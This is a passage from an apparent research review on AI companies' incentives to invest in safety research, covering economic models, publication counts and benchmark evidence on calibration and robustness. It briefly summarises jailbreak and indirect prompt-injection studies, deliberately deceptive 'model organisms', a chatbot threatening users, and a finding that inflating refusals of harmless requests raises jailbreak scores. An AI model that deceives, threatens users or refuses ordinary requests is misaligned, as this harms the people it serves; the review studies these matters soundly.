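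| Substitutability | Compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Compared with the level that maximises market welfare | Compared with the best level once consumers' harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less | 28% less |
| γ = 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more | 20% less |

At γ = 0.8, firms invest too little once the uncompensated harm exceeds about 22% of b. Harm to bystanders would enter the equation in the same way, so in the earlier argument about third parties, even a moderate amount of outside harm would outweigh the effect of competition. However, safety training lowers a firm's costs, so the firm sells more, and more sales mean more of any accidents that training cannot prevent. If most of the harm comes from such accidents, the best level of investment could even be lower.

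Tsoy also treats safety as a single quantity that improves with data, so applying the results to uncertainty quantification, interpretability and robustness is an inference. Robustness fits fairly well, since training a model on attacks is one of Tsoy's examples. Calibration may also fit where more data from a firm's own customers improves it. Another appendix allows for several safety properties, but each still has to improve with data, and it isn't clear that mechanistic interpretability does. Part of Tsoy's model may still apply to interpretability, because a firm that rents a closed AI model can't study its internals and so can't make up for interpretability research that the provider neglects.

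### A weak safety rule that backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a supply chain with no competition. The simplest version has one provider and one downstream firm. They agree how to share the revenue, the provider brings the technology to some level of safety, and the firm can then raise that level. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety. Each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last.

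Suppose revenue equals the final safety level and the players split it equally. The provider raises safety from 0 to 0.25, and the firm raises it from 0.25 to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the players were already achieving. The provider can stop investing, because the firm must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The firm stays because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, stopping would have reduced the provider's profit, because the firm would have reached only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both players something, some rule of this kind will lower safety.

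Rules for both players can have the opposite effect. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the firm must reach 1, safety doubles and each player's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Promises alone can't achieve this, because once the provider has reached 0.5, the firm would rather stop at 0.75, which would raise its own profit to 0.3125 and leave the provider with 0.125. The provider foresees this and invests less. The rules make each player's promise credible, which may help to explain why some companies ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the players could invest in performance as well as safety, and again found both effects.

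In this example, an unregulated supply chain provides half the safety that would maximise its own profit, whereas Tsoy's firms provide more than that. This is because each player in Laufer and colleagues' model pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, and has no rivals to win customers from.

A weak safety requirement does not backfire in Tsoy's model, which differs from the model by Laufer and colleagues in how a downstream firm responds when the provider does less. Tsoy's firms make up the difference until total safety reaches k_m, so a requirement below k_m changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated firm adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done, so a cut by the provider makes the final product less safe. This normally deters the provider from cutting, but a weak rule removes that deterrent. Researchers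 could test which response is more realistic by checking whether firms do more safety work after a provider cuts back.

### Races to be first

Both supply-chain models assume that safety makes a product more profitable, whereas race models assume that it slows a company down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple race model in which teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI.

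In the model, each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

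Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so this costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and five teams face a 60% chance of disaster.

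Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. This result applies to information about capability, so it isn't an argument against publishing calibration figures or safety test results.

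In this model, any increase in safety reduces a team's lead. The model leaves out customers, so a safer AI is no easier to sell. It therefore applies best to work that delays a release, such as testing against attackers. It is wrong about robustness that a product needs before it can go on sale, because that work helps a team compete.

More recent race models examine when companies or countries would slow down:

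- *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of impatience, of the danger that each company imposes on everyone else, and of the contest for first place. It also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.
- *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. A country that loses safely still receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W has much the same role as enmity in the 2013 model, so a small W makes racing less attractive.
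- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, the same for every player. Its main model can therefore predict when players will launch a dangerous system, but not how much safety research they will pay for. The paper proposes letting them choose their spending as an extension.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by having participants choose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain what they chose. These results support the assumption that rivalry changes how people treat safety. But the experiment's design gave unsafe development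 an advantage, so the results can't show whether cutting safety work helps AI companies win.

### When full explanations hurt customers

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model of explanation methods, the part of interpretability that companies can sell most directly. Two firms offer a product that relies on AI, such as a loan decision. A policymaker decides how much of each decision a firm should explain, and whether this is optional or mandatory. The firms choose whether to offer explanations (if this is optional), then their quality, then their prices. Customers differ in how much they care about quality and in which style of explanation suits them.

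A customer's satisfaction with a firm is

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

where V is the basic value of the product, q is its quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the loss from an explanation that doesn't suit the customer. It depends on the distance d between the firm's style and the one the customer would like, on how much such a mismatch matters (t), and on the share of the decision that the firm explains (ξ), from 0 for no explanation to 1 for a full one.

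Without explanations, a customer at a distance of 0.2 from one firm and 0.8 from the other prefers the nearer firm by 0.6t, so that firm can charge up to 0.6t more than an equally good rival without losing the sale. If both firms explain half of each decision, the advantage falls to 0.3t. If both explain everything, it disappears and the firms have to compete on price. Their profits can then fall so low that they leave the market, which hurts the customers the policy was meant to help. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore find that firms may withhold part of an explanation even though providing it costs them nothing.

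Their result concerns full explanations, so it is not a case against every mandate. In the 2022 model, a mandate at a well-chosen level generally leaves society at least as well off as an optional standard, although it adds nothing when customers care little about explanations. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Marketing Science*, models a policymaker who maximises only the benefit to consumers, and finds that flexible policies do better than either full transparency or no regulation. *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers* (Davis), the university's summary of the research, adds that less than full explanation can encourage firms to offer better products.

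The result depends on treating an explanation as a feature that customers enjoy. The model contains no accidents or third parties, and its explanations never reveal a fault, though real ones can. Mohammadi and colleagues themselves describe a neural network from the 1990s that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk of dying. Those patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that trusted the network would have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. The model leaves out the benefit of finding such errors, so it can't show whether companies do too little of the interpretability research that finds them.

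### What would decide between the models

These models predict neither that companies will always neglect safety nor that profit will reliably lead them to invest the right amount. In the supply-chain and race models, players could often do better with a binding agreement. In Tsoy's model, firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more data. In Laufer and colleagues' model, both players would gain from rules that bound them. In the race models, teams would be safer if they could all agree to take more precautions.

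The models disagree about whether competition encourages safety work. Measuring how a company's market share changes when it does more safety work than its rivals, after subtracting any sales it loses through delay, would help most to settle this. Competition encourages safety if the company gains share, as in Tsoy's model, and discourages it if the company loses share, as in a race. None of the four main models estimates this change from market data. A researcher could try to estimate it by tracking business customers' spending after one provider improves its calibration, or postpones a release for more testing, while its competitors do not.

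Whether companies underinvest may well depend on the research area, because customers reward some kinds of safety work more than others. Even where safety wins customers, investment could be too low, so researchers would also need to measure how much of the cost of accidents falls on people whom the company doesn't compensate.

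## How much research on the three areas is published, and who publishes it?

Papers are the easiest part of a company's safety research to count because they are public. They cover only the first of the four stages of adoption and don't show how much a company spends, but they show which problems companies and universities work on publicly. Recent counts find a lot of interpretability research. Their figures for robustness depend heavily on definitions, and none has a separate figure for uncertainty quantification.

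### What three leading companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. By "safe" they meant unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, so they excluded work on ordinary product quality. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, kept papers that one of the companies had posted or whose first author worked at one, and put each paper in the category that fit best.

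Of the 80 papers found, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, the largest category. Another 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, 10 (13%) about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 fell into seven other categories.

Uncertainty quantification had no category. Some work on it could have gone under "honest AI" (3 papers), which included getting models to communicate their beliefs accurately. Work on abstention could have gone under robustness, where Delaney and his co-authors discuss chatbots that decline to comment in unusual situations. The interpretability category covered only the study of a model's internals, which left out the explanation tools that a bank might buy.

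### Which motives favour the work

Since companies don't publish all their research, Delaney and colleagues also judged how far three commercial motives favour each category. The first is reputation, which helps attract customers and staff. The second is regulation, which may require safety research or make it wise to prepare. The third is usefulness, since some safety research improves the product. They left out the values of founders and employees because it is unclear how these affect the choice between categories.

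Companies have all three motives to work on robustness. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Regulators may demand strong evidence that driverless cars and surgical robots are reliable. A robust model is also more useful because customers can trust it with higher-stakes work. Its peak performance may fall as it becomes more cautious, but Delaney and colleagues think this tradeoff will often be worthwhile.

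The commercial case for interpretability is weaker. Most customers won't notice progress in it, although skilled job applicants will. If the law comes to require explanations, a company that understands its models will have an advantage, but the company's own progress might also bring such a law sooner. Better understanding should help engineers improve models, which is why Critch expected interpretability to become less neglected, but nobody can predict which improvements it will produce.

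These motives don't explain very well why interpretability had almost twice as many papers as robustness. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that the interpretability work reflects Anthropic's values and history. They credit Anthropic with 12 of the interpretability papers, though they give the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another. Either way, Anthropic published roughly two-thirds of them, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published only five to seven in 31 months. If this explanation is right, the 24% share is weak evidence that the market rewards interpretability, and the area could shrink if Anthropic changed its priorities.

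Delaney and colleagues expected three categories to stay neglected:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** are models that researchers deliberately build with a flaw, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. This work has little immediate commercial value and may alarm the public.
- **Multi-agent safety** deals with harm that arises when several AI systems interact. It is hard to say which company is to blame for such harm.
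- **Safety by design** looks for alternatives to current methods that would be safer from the start, for example by allowing mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. Any payoff is distant.

None of these is among the three areas examined here. For interpretability and robustness, Delaney and colleagues mostly found no reason to expect much less research in future. Their forecast for honest AI is the closest they came to one for uncertainty quantification. They expected companies to do more work on honest AI, because fewer false outputs would open new markets, but thought companies might not publish it.

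Their analysis shows whether each motive encourages or discourages research, but the ratings are judgements. A company can also have a motive to do some research without having a motive to do enough.

### Companies compared with universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for papers with authors at several institutions.

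On this measure, about one in six of the companies' papers were on safety or reliability, compared with about one in eight of the universities'. The universities still published more such papers, 438 compared with 255, because they published more papers overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for safety research than any of the six universities.

Citation totals can depend on a single paper, though. Strauss and colleagues note that their data appear to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. All the OpenAI papers in their data had 17,709 citations in total.

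Their main finding is that company research concentrates on work done before a model's release, especially alignment and testing. To see how much research dealt with risks after release, they searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and other sensitive subjects. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician". The search terms appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Both figures are probably too low because the word lists were short.

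Two of these subjects make a useful comparison:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Share of company output | Share of university output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, coding errors and factual mistakes | 24 | 28 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to factual errors as universities did, but only a third as large a share to misinformation. We would expect this pattern from the economic argument, since a wrong answer annoys the customer, while misinformation mostly harms other people. This evidence is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and the subjects are close to the three areas but not the same.

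The focus on pre-release work also affects the three areas differently. A company can study a model's internals or attack its safeguards before releasing it. But researchers can't fully test calibration on real users' questions, or robustness under real conditions, without data from deployed systems. Companies hold the logs and incident reports, and Strauss and colleagues point out that independent researchers rarely get comparable access. Universities therefore can't easily do this testing, even though they publish more papers.

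### From robustness to interpretability

The earliest of these counts has more papers on robustness than on interpretability. For CSET, Toner and Acharya grouped papers into clusters based on which ones cited each other, then looked for clusters about safety. They found three on robustness, with 6,154 papers, and two on interpretability, with 5,004. They estimated that about 5,600 of the robustness papers and 4,200 of the interpretability papers were relevant.

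Most of the robustness papers were about adversarial examples, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a model mistake it for a speed limit sign. These clusters had almost no papers before 2014 but grew rapidly from about 2017. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because researchers use it in so many parts of machine learning. A large count for robustness is therefore weak evidence of much research on robustness to new environments. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* similarly found that the words "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" are scattered across many clusters of AI research.

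The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability papers. China was much further behind, although its robustness research had been growing rapidly. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged European interpretability research, because it seemed that the law might give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

Interpretability has since overtaken adversarial robustness at the main machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three of them, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. It labelled 2,328 as safety papers. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020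 to 2022, but interpretability passed it in 2023. Over the whole period, 657 papers were on interpretability, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It mainly studied how rarely safety research deals with racial harm, but it also counted safety papers by topic. Of 2,182 safety papers, 761 were on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming and 127 on adversarial robustness.

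These counts can also test the forecast about neglected topics. The three-conference count included 5 papers on model organisms and 45 on multi-agent safety. These figures fit the forecast only loosely, because they cover all authors and the forecast was about companies.

### Who writes the conference papers

Companies contribute a modest part of this growth. In the three-conference count, Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies had authors on at most about a tenth of the total. MATS, a fellowship programme, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

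Organisations and funders dedicated to safety are also becoming a smaller part of the field. The researchers could link 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 to an organisation or funder on their list, but only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. Most of the growth comes from researchers outside these groups. Growth in published research doesn't necessarily mean that companies have found a reason to pay for it, since universities and philanthropists may be supplying the research that companies don't.

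A broader definition produces a different list of companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project run by CSET, counts articles on AI safety across the research literature. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 326 articles from Microsoft, 241 from IBM and 93 from Robert Bosch, which makes car parts. The 2024 analysis of the three leading AI companies covered none of these firms. Carnegie Mellon has 646 articles, more than any company. ETO calls its standard for including articles liberal, which tends to raise the totals.

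### The missing figure for uncertainty quantification

The main counts treat the three areas as follows:

| Count | Interpretability | Robustness | Uncertainty quantification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 5,004 papers in two clusters | 6,154 papers in three clusters, mostly on attacks | Not one of the areas covered |
| Delaney and colleagues | 19 papers, mechanistic only | 10 papers | No category |
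| Strauss and colleagues | A category of its own, which includes explanations | Split between testing and security | No category |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 657 papers | 298 papers on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming | No separate count |
| Silva and Oduro | 761 papers | 127 papers on adversarial robustness, 422 on red-teaming | Part of a separate "reliability" class |

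The last row shows how much the counts depend on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro put uncertainty estimation, explanations of finished models and the robustness of narrow vision models under reliability, because they didn't want to count every general improvement in reliability as safety. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller included robustness and uncertainty in safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, Silva and Oduro's method put 27% under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Most of the rest went to ethics.

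The lack of a figure doesn't mean there is little research on uncertainty. Some of it is published in statistics, where conformal prediction began, and some in papers about hallucinations or testing. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data) among the notable clusters of safety research. That topic overlaps with uncertainty quantification but leaves out most work on calibration. To get a usable figure, someone would have to search for calibration, abstention, conformal prediction and related terms, then separate papers about measuring uncertainty from papers that merely report it.

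It does mean that nobody can use these counts to show that uncertainty quantification gets less attention than the other two areas.

### What the counts miss

Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to go unpublished, because a paper about a defence can help attackers defeat it, whereas publishing interpretability research is relatively unproblematic. If the three companies published all their interpretability papers but only half of their robustness papers, they would have written 19 on interpretability and 20 on robustness, rather than the 19 and 10 that were published, and their apparent preference for interpretability would disappear. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their work they publish.

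Companies may be investing plenty in robustness research that they keep secret, so the area could be less neglected than the paper counts suggest. The research could still do less good than it would if companies shared it. When one company keeps a defence to itself, its competitors' customers remain exposed until those competitors find the same defence, and several companies may pay to solve the same problem.

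Companies also publish very little on some of the methods they use. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their data on moderation and filtering, although these methods are widely deployed. A fall in publications also may not mean a fall in research. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps because it was guarding results from competitors or shifting from pure research towards products.

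Conference counts also miss public work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference and that researchers often release new results as preprints and blog posts. To build a collection of safety papers, they had to add material from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

Secrecy makes it hard to calculate what share of a company's research is about safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated this share from 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, using a language model to classify each as safety research or not from its title alone. The estimated share fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

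These trends are weak evidence of the companies' priorities. A title may not show what a paper is about, and a paper in a list is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. One commenter pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can calculate safety's share of their total research from public sources. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on science, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke acknowledged that the units were not comparable and planned a second version. Even a corrected count would not separate uncertainty, interpretability and robustness.

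Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Its list of OpenAI's safety teams includes interpretability and robustness. But an engineer who makes a product more reliable may not belong to a safety team, so these figures probably leave out much of the reliability work that customers pay for.

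A topic's share of papers can also fall while the number of papers on it rises. In Silva and Oduro's data, the share of safety papers on interpretability and the small related topic of monitoring fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The number of these papers rose from 19 to about 417, but safety research as a whole grew even faster.

Neither number shows whether there is enough research. Research is underprovided if the harm that further projects would prevent outweighs their cost. By that test, a field with 400 papers a year can be too small even if a field with 10 is large enough. To judge this for interpretability, researchers would need to know how often its findings have led a company to fix a model or stop a release, and how much harm that prevented.

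## Do more capable models become calibrated and robust without dedicated research?

Companies spend heavily on making models more capable because customers pay for capability. If this spending also makes models calibrated and robust, a shortage of dedicated research would do little harm. Otherwise, somebody has to pay for calibration and robustness separately, and the reasons for underinvestment apply in full. The evidence suggests that greater capability brings some kinds of robustness but not others. Whether it improves calibration depends heavily on how researchers measure calibration.

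### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether scores on safety benchmarks simply follow capability. Their main analysis of language models had three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. Rescale each benchmark so that the average score is 0 and all twelve have the same spread.
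2. Find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most between models, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. This sum is the model's capabilities score. It captured about 71% of the variation. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and a large Mixtral model scored 4.85.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if it is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

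Ren and colleagues set up every safety score so that higher meant safer. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with capabilities is hardly distinguishable from another capability test. They called correlations below 40% low.

"Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with general capability. Its title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. This practice makes it harder for buyers to reward safety. A company can train a larger model, see its score on one of these benchmarks rise, and advertise the model as safer. Customers who pay extra for that safety are then paying a second time for capability.

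### Why the measure of calibration matters

Ren and colleagues compared accuracy with two measures of calibration. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error groups answers by confidence, squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both, but their correlations with accuracy were very different:

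| Measure | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Some algebra explains the difference. Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence c, and let p be the share of them that are correct. Each correct answer adds (1 − c)² to the Brier score and each wrong one adds c², so the average is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

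The first term, (p − c)², is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second, p(1 − p), is refinement, which doesn't contain c and shrinks as p approaches 1. The Brier score is the average of their sum over all confidence levels.

Consider two models that each state the same confidence for every answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error term | Refinement term | Brier score |
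|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Model B is overconfident, but it has a much better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated model A because it gets more answers right. B would still score slightly better than A even if it assigned 52% confidence to every answer, 38 points below its accuracy.

The Brier score is still useful, because its refinement term also rewards a model for distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose model C is 60% accurate like A, but gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 30%, and is right at exactly those rates. Its refinement term is 0.15 instead of 0.24. But an improvement in the score from one model to the next doesn't show whether the confidence figures got better or the model just became more capable. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration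 methods on a single model.

More accurate models were only slightly better calibrated by the RMS measure. Turning a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat product raised the calibration error by 11.5% on average. So at least one step that companies take for commercial reasons seems to have made calibration worse.

### Calibration in newer models

Several later results that seem to show scale improving calibration rely on the Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. *ConfidenceBench* found that the larger model within a generation always had the lower Brier score, and interpreted this as better calibration. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasts about simulated worlds, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.634 with a general index of capability.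 We would expect both results if the larger models got more questions right without being better calibrated.

Studies that separate calibration from accuracy find less improvement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured how well calibrated base models are about the meaning of their answers, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in the settings where its theory predicts good calibration. It notes that earlier research found gains with scale on multiple-choice questions. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared models' uncertainty while writing with their error in predicting real text. The gap between the two closed very slowly with scale. At the paper's exponent of −0.10, doubling the training data cuts the gap by about 7%, and cutting it by 90% would take ten billion times as much data.

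*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how capability can improve calibration by accident. The small models it tested typically stated 80% to 100% confidence, whatever their size. The larger ones were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to that range, not because they were more cautious.

Improvement of this kind doesn't carry over to harder work. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy on a test rises from 50% to 85%, its overconfidence falls from 40 points to 5. But if it then gets only 60% of harder questions right, its overconfidence rises to 30 points. Similarly, the paper found that one Qwen model needed almost no correction on a science test but a very large one on a test built around common misconceptions. Since customers give better models harder jobs, a company could keep improving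 its models for years without eliminating their overconfidence.

Some recent models are much better calibrated. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8%, and that the two differed by an average of only 2.7 points when answers were grouped by confidence. Many other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave nearly every answer very high confidence. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it trained Opus 4.6, so this result can't show whether size or dedicated training was responsible. But the researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically for calibration, and its calibration rivalled that of the leading commercial models. The comparison isn't quite even, because they had given the small model extra training in chemistry and tested the commercial models unmodified. Even so, good calibration doesn't seem to require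 enormous scale if researchers work on it directly.

### Hard inputs and hostile inputs

People have argued about robustness from first principles for years. One side expects a sufficiently intelligent system not to fall for trivial tricks. The other replies that attackers get more capable too, and that even humans see optical illusions. Ren and colleagues set out both sides and concluded that such arguments predict test results poorly. Their own results divided sharply:

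| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, replaced words and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word replacements | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |
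| GCG | Text that an algorithm optimises to break safeguards | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| PGD | Tiny changes to an image, calculated to mislead the model | −41.8% |

More capable models did better on inputs that were simply difficult, but not on attacks aimed at their safeguards or calculated from their weaknesses. ANLI and AdvGLUE began as attacks on weaker models, but for newer models they had become ordinary hard questions. Scores on the AdvGLUE questions had a 61.7% correlation with capability even without the attacks, so the attacks hardly changed what the test measured.

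This division resembles the economic one between failures that annoy customers and attacks that harm outsiders. The photograph result supports Critch's view that companies will supply robustness to changing environments anyway, although difficult photographs are only one kind of distribution shift.

The negative figures are weaker evidence that capability makes models easier to attack. A less capable model may appear safe because it fails at the harmful task. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in one of the tests they use. The image-attack figure comes from 63 models that developers trained specifically to resist attacks, so it can't show what happens without dedicated work.

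A test's scoring format also affects its results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. In one part of the analysis, two tests tended to rank models more alike if they shared a scoring format than if they tested the same concept. ANLI is scored on labels and jailbreak tests on free text, so some of the contrast between their results may come from the scoring.

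Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company can therefore improve its jailbreak score by making its chatbot refuse more requests of every kind. That drives customers away, and a more capable model doesn't automatically avoid the tradeoff. Their main findings held for models from before and after October 2024, but they did not cover calibration.

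Later studies of attacks have mostly found a weak link with capability:

- *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition to attack 22 models. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack, but the exceptions were large. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a proportional difference in robustness.
- Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a later competition with 13 models, in which attackers hid instructions in emails, web pages and code. The correlation between capability and the attackers' success rate was −0.31, which again slightly favours the more capable models, but with so few models it could easily be chance.
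- Wang and colleagues compared capability with resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.08 for 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 after they expanded the group to 41. They could not rule out that the increase was chance.

None of these repeats the clearly negative result of 2024. The newer evidence suggests that greater capability helps models resist attacks slightly at most, and far less than it helps them handle hard questions.

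### Agents that fail less often but not more predictably

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks.

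The researchers had the agents attempt each task five times under identical conditions. They then reworded the instructions, made some tool calls fail and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

They calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness, predictability and safety, which here means avoiding harmful mistakes. They measured robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% after rewording scores 0.75. Dividing by normal accuracy allows a strong agent to be compared with a weak one.

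Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. There were moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. The overall figure averages consistency, robustness and predictability, though, and consistency isn't one of the three areas examined here. The separate results are more mixed:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but most agents were still badly overconfident in customer service |
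| Discrimination (giving successes higher confidence than failures) | Generally better in customer service; no clear gain on GAIA, and worse in some of the newest models |
| Robustness to tool failures and format changes | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Very uneven between models, with modest gains in the latest ones |

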